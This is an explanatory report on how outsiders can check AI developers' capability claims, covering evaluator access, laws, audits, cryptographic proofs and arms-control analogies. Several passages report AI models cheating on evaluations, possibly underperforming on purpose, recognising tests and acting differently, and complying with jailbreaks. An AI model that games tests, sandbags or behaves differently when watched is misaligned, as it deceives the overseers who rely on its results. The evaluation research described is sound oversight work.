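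The two sides then agree on which version of the model the evaluator will test, with which tools, and for how long. If the claim is about a product, the evaluator should test the version that customers get. This needs to be in writing. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, ranked second on LMArena in a version that the public could not download.

The evaluator also needs bugs that the model has not trained on. If the agent fixes 90% of published bugs but only 70% of equally hard unpublished ones, a likely explanation is that the model trained on the published ones. Keeping test bugs secret is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers, because every bug passes through them. A contract can forbid the developer to store the bugs or train on them, but the evaluator cannot easily check compliance. The safest course is to replace the bugs after each test.

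The evaluator sets limits on the agent's attempts, running time and spending per bug before seeing any results. It should include the developer's own budget among those it tests, because failure on a tenth of that budget would not refute the developer's claim.

The agent then has to attempt enough bugs for the result to mean something. If it fixes 41 out of 50, its success rate is 82%, with a margin of error of

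1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 50) = 0.106,

or about 11 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%, so the test does not refute the claim of 90%. If the agent fixed 328 out of 400 different bugs, the range would narrow to between 78% and 86%, and the claim would look inflated. Running the same 50 bugs eight times each would not have the same effect. Repetition shows how much the agent's performance varies from one attempt to the next, but the 50 bugs may still be easier or harder than most.

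The last step is publication. Before the test, the developer and evaluator should agree that the evaluator will publish whatever it finds, including the margin of error and any access the developer refused. The developer can have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to point out factual errors and request the removal of details that would help attackers. Such comments improve the report, but letting the developer veto it would turn outside testing into another form of selective disclosure.

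### What each level of access can settle

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface to check whether customers get the advertised performance on a given date. Such tests reveal much less about dangerous abilities, because a refusal to help with a cyberattack looks the same whether or not the model could have carried one out.

A version without safeguards removes that ambiguity. Evaluators learn still more if they can read the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, had this access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which could otherwise have inflated the scores.

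Neither kind of access shows how a developer arrived at its own published figure. That takes internal records, such as logs of every test, lists of training data and messages between staff. These can show how many versions the developer tried, how much human help the result involved, and what the company knew when it made the claim. Even these records cannot establish the upper limit of a model's ability, which also depends on elicitation.

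For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions as an easier substitute for records. The answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. But they were OpenAI's own statements, so their reliability depends on how strong OpenAI's reasons were for answering truthfully.

cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports that Anthropic has offered outside assessors access close to an employee's, so that they could monitor training, safeguards and development over a long period and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. OpenAI said it would support similar reviews. Assessors with that access could also check Anthropic's capability claims, but only if their terms let them investigate those claims and publish their findings.

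### Who does the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Claude Mythos Preview, has an American counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both get early access to models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American body in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. "Voluntary" may understate the pressure on American companies, since the Commerce Department also issued the June order that took two Anthropic models offline.

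| Evaluator | Who pays | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | British taxpayers | The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain |
| CAISI | American taxpayers | Its department promotes American AI abroad |
| METR | Donors | A developer can refuse it access next time |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissioned work | OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath benchmark |
| Artificial Analysis | Companies that buy its data and services | Its market includes the industry it ranks |

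CAISI's conflict of interest is greatest when it tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

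Lutnick had a reason to welcome that result, but other researchers could repeat the tests because DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download. A biased tester would have found it easier to skew the choice of what to measure than the results. CAISI, for example, tested whether the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives but ran no equivalent test for American narratives. The direction of any bias is also hard to predict, because a government that wants to sell its own country's AI has a reason to make a rival look weak, while officials who want a larger budget have a reason to make the rival look strong.

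METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. Its best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated this at 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4.5 hours. Quoting the estimate without the range makes it sound far more precise than it is.

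METR also disclosed that its GPT-5 report, unlike its other reports, needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The better access therefore came with less control over publication. Readers can take the disclosed approval requirement into account, but they cannot know what the report would have contained without it.

Developers can also decide whether an outside review takes place. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises one if it heavily redacts a risk report on a highly capable model, but the company decides whether a report meets that description.

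Commercial testers have a reason to be quick and to cover every new model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored Google's model at 53 on the testing company's own index, level with GPT-6 Astra. Google was still offering Argon only to selected users, so most readers could not repeat the test. The article's headline finding, that Argon matched Astra at 60% of the cost per task, relied on a temporary half-price offer, as the article made clear. At the standard price, Argon would cost $3.98 a task against Astra's $3.26, or about 20% more.

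### Why tests for danger miss exaggeration

AISI, CAISI and METR mostly test whether a model can do at least a certain amount of harm. Suppose a developer says its model can break into 95% of company networks, and a government tester wants to know whether it can break into any. One success is enough to show that it can. The developer could then advertise that the government had confirmed its model was dangerous, although nobody had checked the 95% figure.

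A safety tester also has little reason to challenge a developer that overstates a danger, because the overstatement usually leads to stronger safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after what it called preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Preliminary evidence is enough to justify a precaution, but advertising a capability requires evidence that the model really has it.

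Safety tests concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while companies sell AI for legal work, medicine and customer service. A model can therefore go through every government test without anyone checking the claims used to sell it.

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, making a model seem less capable than it is. On part of RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research engineering, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an older Claude Sonnet model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, so the difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. In 2024, Google security researchers raised the best score on one group of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100%, largely by giving the model proper tools. Google DeepMind's own score on a research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated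 it to allow several attempts.

Such underclaims need not be deliberate, but they can benefit a developer, since a low score on a dangerous task may let it avoid stronger safeguards. An outside evaluator with a week of access may get no higher a score than the developer did. Evaluators should therefore report how hard they tried to raise the score and whether it was still rising when they stopped.

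Models are also making tests harder to interpret. In work METR published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, which concern how a model behaves, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

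### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave different answers to this question. The answer matters because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, people might lose control of AI systems that could fully build their own successors. Outsiders also have almost no way to check the answer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Experiments per active researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began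 counting in January 2025.

These figures measure activity. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the 3.1 figure measures running time and does not mean research is three times faster. An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown along with the number of experiments, and that the overall pace of progress probably would not match its figures.

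OpenAI's success rates are closer to what outsiders want to know. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and success generally rose between January and July. But OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and researchers chose which tasks to delegate. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents were bad at, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

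OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

The November figures do not contradict OpenAI's claim of a "research intern", because its definition allows for human direction and does not specify a success rate. A person who finished fewer than half of their half-day tasks without help would be a weak intern by most standards, but the definition is too loose for outsiders to refute the claim. This is a common weakness of milestones that a company sets and assesses itself.

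Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. One heading reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next finding is that AI is automating some components of research while people remain involved. Decrypt reported that the lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's role in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

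All of these statements could be true, because speeding up one part of a job may do little for the whole. METR (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Mythos increased the amount of code its staff merged eightfold. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.3/8, or about 74%, of its original time, which makes it about 1.36 times as fast. Labs might disagree about whether that speedup is meaningful or insignificant.

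Staff estimates of the overall effect are higher but unreliable. METR quotes self-reported productivity gains of about 4 times from Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview and about 2 times from its own research, and notes that both sources include strong warnings about these figures. In an earlier METR experiment, in 2025, programming tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are long out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

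The two labs also had different incentives. OpenAI's progress towards an automated researcher appeals to investors. Google DeepMind made its finding in a risk assessment, where significant acceleration would have been bad news and might have called for stronger precautions. Neither incentive shows that a lab misreported anything. DeepMind's report has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but its assessment of research speed has no such section.

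Outsiders can measure how fast released models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a faster pace on three of four measures, starting around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change in pace. But several causes fit this timing, including new training methods and larger computing budgets, so outsiders cannot tell from the trend how much of the development work AI did.

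Experts who met at Georgetown University in July 2025 had already run into this difficulty. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes some observers who take AI's growing use in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. In a post accompanying OpenAI's *Research acceleration* data, a member of the company's team conceded that by default only a few labs would see such acceleration happen, and asked other companies to publish their figures too.

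More figures from more companies would help, but an independent evaluator inside a lab could gather better evidence. It could draw a random sample of agent sessions and have people judge the results without knowing which month each came from. It could also randomly assign comparable projects to teams with and without the newest agents and compare how long they took. A lab racing its competitors would be reluctant to withhold its best tools from half its teams, so the first method is more realistic.

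### What the law reaches in late 2026

Laws written for frontier AI mainly aim to stop developers from hiding danger. Older laws on advertising and investment do more to restrain boasting.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach exaggerated ability? | Does it reach concealed risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the claim concerns catastrophic risk | Yes |
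| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Only in statements the act covers | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Mainly in information given to regulators | Yes |
| Consumer-protection law | In force | Yes, in marketing | Only if the omission misleads customers |
| Securities law | In force | Yes, if it misleads investors | Yes, if investors would consider it important |

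California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must say how far outside evaluators took part, but they do not have to use any. The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from a developer's models, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

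Read literally, that ban would apply to a company that hid evidence that its model could help make a biological weapon, and might also apply to one that invented such evidence to impress investors. It would not apply to a company that exaggerated its model's skill at programming or law. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of what a leading developer can raise from one successful announcement.

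New York's law is similar. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and lets the attorney general sue over missing reports and false statements. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power to investigate. The European Commission can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that supplies misleading information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code that most leading developers have signed also calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

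The act may also reward developers for understating a model's capability. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the act classifies models by risk using benchmark performance. A developer whose model looks less capable could therefore avoid some duties. The act limits this by presuming that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations belongs in the stricter class, regardless of its scores.

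None of these three laws would do much about the "research intern" claim. The claim concerns productivity inside a company, so it is not clearly a statement about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI was not advertising a product to consumers. An investor who sued would have to show that a claim about such a loosely defined milestone was false.

In December 2026, Transformer compared three proposals for stronger rules that Congress was considering. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see the records that outside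 testers lack.

### The argument over mandatory audits

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit proposals in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

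That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). A company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill, or prefer one federal rule to many state ones, without contradicting itself. But audits are the part of regulation that would let outsiders check what the company says about itself, so its opposition to them weakens its case for being trusted.

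Some critics of audits, according to cnBeta, fear that large laboratories want strict rules as a "moat", because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff while small companies and open-source projects cannot. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. California's heavier duties, for example, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. A regulator could instead assign auditors and charge developers a fee. But the supply of qualified people is limited, and many of them have worked for the companies they would examine or hope to.

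Even an independent audit may not test a capability claim. Most proposals ask an auditor to check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, and a company can follow that plan while exaggerating what its models can do. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest requiring developers to state which capability claims their tests are meant to support, and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims, before anyone deploys their AI systems in a critical field such as healthcare. An auditor would then have a specific claim to check, and the developer would find it harder to present a narrow test result as proof of a general ability.

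## Checking claims without giving away secrets

An auditor who can read a developer's records may also learn its training methods and the weak points in its security. A government that lets a rival test a military system gives the rival a chance to prepare countermeasures. Honest parties can therefore have good reasons to refuse inspection, and outsiders cannot easily tell them from parties that lack the capability they claim. Cryptographers and chip makers are developing ways to check a claim about an AI system while its owner keeps the system secret.

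### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem has prevented many arms-control agreements. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating. But if they also learn where the inspected state's forces are weak, the inspecting state may do better by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection can catch cheating without revealing too much about those weaknesses, the two sides cannot agree.

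Suppose a state has promised not to build a weapon. Each secret attempt costs it 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and success would leave it 60 better off than if the deal collapsed. The deal itself is worth 10 to the state, which loses that benefit if the attempt succeeds or if inspectors detect it. With a chance of detection *p*, the state keeps its promise if

10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*) ≥ 0.1 × 60 − 1,

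which means that *p* must be at least 44%. If attempts succeed 15% of the time, *p* must be at least 76%. Now suppose that any inspection able to catch more than 60% of attempts would expose so much that the rival would rather attack. A deal can still work if attempts succeed 10% of the time, but not if they succeed 15% of the time.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Britain resisted inspections in the interwar years because they might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them so it could watch Germany. The powers did limit their largest warships, which they could count by spying. The United States and the Soviet Union also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past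 two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. AI has the same disadvantage as cyber weapons, since similar chips can be used to train a military system or run a customer service chatbot. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verifying limits on superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which verification has worked before. That may be true of a dedicated government project, but the companies closest to building such systems also sell AI to the public.

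### Commitments that a lab opens later

A cryptographic commitment lets a lab fix a statement now and reveal it later. Suppose a lab predicts that its unreleased model will solve 41 of the 50 problems in next month's contest, but does not want rivals to know yet. It writes "41 of 50" followed by a long random number, computes a hash of the whole line, and publishes the hash, as Anthropic did for its vulnerability reports. After the contest, the lab publishes the line, and anyone can hash it and confirm that the result matches. Without the random number, a rival could hash all 51 possible scores and see which one matched.

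A lab can commit to a score without revealing it by publishing a hash, which takes less than a second to compute on a laptop. But a dishonest lab could publish 51 hashes, one for each possible score, and later reveal the contents of only the correct one. A public register can prevent this if it ties every hash to a named lab and requires the lab to reveal the contents of all its hashes by a set date.

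A lab can also hash a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An evaluator who receives the hash before releasing the test questions can later confirm that the lab did not train the model on those questions after seeing them.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to use one for a benchmark score:

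1. The lab converts its model into a long list of arithmetic conditions and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on the benchmark.
3. For each question, it produces a proof that a model with that hash gives that answer.
4. It combines the proofs into a certificate for the total score.
5. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can ask the lab to prove that the same model produced it.

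Customers can check a provider by challenging a random sample of its answers. If the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, challenging 60 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

South and colleagues tested the method on small models, including a copy of GPT-2, but proofs now work on much larger ones. In the table, the time for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the time for FlashProve from *Maverick* (2026), and the others from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. A token is a word or part of a word.

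| Prototype | Model | Time to produce a proof | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

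A proof for all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would take about five hours on one chip at Sable's speed. It would cost about $13 at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request, if each question and answer fits within 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs leak a little information, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

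Anthropic built FlashProve to prove a model's arithmetic while keeping its weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to check whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. By default, each proof covers a single token, but a leading model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The proof also would not cover the web searches or programs that an agent uses.

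Both systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which slightly changes its behaviour. Solberg reports that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. A lab could therefore prove a score for a model that differs a little from the one it sells. The lab would have to serve the converted version to customers or measure the difference.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to govern AI systems in use, said that these proofs still needed research and had been demonstrated only on small models. FlashProve has since extended them to larger models, but they still take too much computation for routine use. A lab can use less demanding checks if it accepts weaker secrecy. In the method that *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes, the lab commits to a record of the whole calculation in about six milliseconds and then reveals only a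 sampled path through it, which exposes the weights along that path.

### Testing inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", in which evaluators run a safety benchmark inside one. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a test program and read its code. The developer then loads encrypted weights, and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The chip hashes the program and the model, runs the test, and signs a statement of what it ran. Only the score leaves the chip, so the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights.

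Running the test inside a trusted execution environment avoids the heavy arithmetic of a zero-knowledge proof, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers it impractical to run a large model entirely inside one because memory is limited and performance is slower. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the chip's signature identifies the code that ran but does not show that the code was trustworthy. Both sides therefore have to examine the test program beforehand.

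They also have to trust the chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it offers on its H100 chips. That exclusion may be acceptable when a company rents chips in someone else's data centre, but it is a serious gap when a government keeps the chip in its own laboratory and has a strong reason to take it apart. China would also have little reason to trust a signing key that an American company had installed on the chip. Two governments could buy a batch of chips together and each dismantle a few, but that would not show whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of the key.

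### What a proven score leaves open

A lab could write a small program that stores the answers to all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. A zero-knowledge proof or a secure chip would correctly confirm that the program scored 100%, but would not show that it has any scientific ability, just as a proof checker does not show that a theorem means what its author says.

If the lab commits to its weights before the evaluator writes the questions, it cannot have stored the answers. It may still have trained on very similar questions, or tested 27 models and certified the one with the luckiest score. The evaluator also has to argue that the questions measure the claimed ability, because cryptography cannot establish that.

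A lab that wants its model to look harmless can test it with a poor prompt and obtain a valid proof that the model failed. An agreement to keep AI below a dangerous level of ability would rely on low scores as evidence of compliance, so outsiders would need to control the prompts and tools as well as verify the computation.

Keeping the method secret also does not hide the achievement. A lab that proves its AI system can break into a well-defended network shows its rivals that such a system is possible, and in Ding's model that knowledge alone can speed them up.

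### Counting computing power

Inspectors can calculate an upper limit on the computation a developer could have used for training, without examining any model. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed and the time available, then compare the total with the developer's declared use and electricity consumption. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In 30 days it can perform at most 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At a more realistic 40% of top speed, the total is about 10<sup>25</sup>, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model needs stricter rules.

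The method is cheap if the developer cooperates, but it misses chips that inspectors do not know about. A developer could also claim that it was using its chips to serve customers when it was actually using them to train a new model. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same computing power, so a fixed limit on computing operations allows more capable models each year.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes voluntary figures on how the company divides its computing power. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, but until then they are its own claims. Cryptography may eventually help check such claims too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Each proof covered a sample of 512 tokens and took 16 to 131 seconds. Training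 a large model takes trillions of tokens, so these proofs could serve as spot checks but not as a record of a whole training run.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs limit how capable their models become, as measured by perplexity, which does not depend on benchmarks or prompts. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, when it has learned from large amounts of text but has not yet been trained to solve problems and follow instructions. Testers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average these values. This average is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

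*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, which are in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that labs agree on limits and not cross one until their ability to monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone.

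OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training, which reduces the risk of contamination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called this measure a good candidate for tracking progress and quoted a commentator from METR who thought it much better than counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

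Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from later training, in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. A limit on loss alone would push labs to do more of that training, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Pachocki did allow for other measurements alongside loss, so Kaplan's objection applies only to relying on loss alone.

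Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so the labs' figures are not comparable. Suppose the proposal forbids a loss below 0.76 and a lab's model has a loss of 0.74. If the lab replaces a tenth of its test code with messy files on which the loss is 1.14, the average rises to 0.78 and the model appears to comply. A lab looking for investors has a reason to overclaim by making its loss look low, but the proposal would give a lab close to the limit a reason to underclaim by making its loss look high.

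An independent body could hold one secret set of test code and run every lab's model on it inside secure hardware. That would make the numbers comparable and harder to manipulate, but it would not measure what later training adds. The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either essay by OpenAI's leaders, whereas Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the labs.

### What states could check, and whether they would agree

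A government can use satellites to count a rival's large data centres and power stations, as Corona counted launch sites. It can also track some chip shipments and test any model the rival releases, but it cannot judge an unreleased model without access to it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the government would also need to know that the rival is not hiding other advanced systems. That might require tracking much of the computing power in the rival's country. Even a thorough search of known data centres would leave some doubt, because a secret model is small enough to copy onto a few disks.

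Zero-knowledge proofs and secure chips could help a strong state prove its strength without showing how its system works. They don't help a state that is bluffing, because it needs to hide the result itself. If checks that protect secrets became reliable and easy to run, a strong state would have fewer innocent reasons to refuse them, and a refusal would look more like weakness. A state that fears attack may still prefer to leave rivals unsure of its strength, like the small power in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

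Such a state would agree only if the deal gave it more than it gains from the doubt, for example an end to sanctions or matching limits on its rival. Its interests can also change with its politics. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. A new leader with less invested in an old bluff may find it easier to give up.

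### Showing restraint

A leading state may want to prove its intentions rather than its abilities. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first. A state can promise this whatever it intends, and the leaders who make the promise may change their minds or leave office.

Making a large sacrifice to signal restraint does not help much either. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 20 to a restrained state. An aggressive state gains the same 20, plus the 50 it expects from dominating others later, so it would make any sacrifice that a restrained state would. Patell and Guest therefore prefer that a state put at risk something it keeps if it honors its promise. The United States could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that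 the host would seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. The chips would have to be worth more to the United States than the 50 it could gain, which might be impossible if advanced AI made it enormously richer. The United States might also take the chips back by force.

Partial reassurance may still be enough, because rivals are uncertain about more than American intentions. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. Multiplied together, these give a 10% risk. If the rival would attack only above 8%, measures that reassured it about American intentions and halved the last chance to 25% would lower the risk to 5% and prevent the attack. But if boasts by American officials and companies then convinced the rival that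 the first two chances were each 80%, the risk would rise to 16%, back above the threshold, even if nobody's intentions had changed.

Company boasts matter as well as official ones. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Rivals can also read restraint as a sign of capability. For example, if the Pentagon publicly restricted its use of AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that it expected to have them soon. Patell and Guest think the benefits of such measures probably outweigh this risk, because the restrictions would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.
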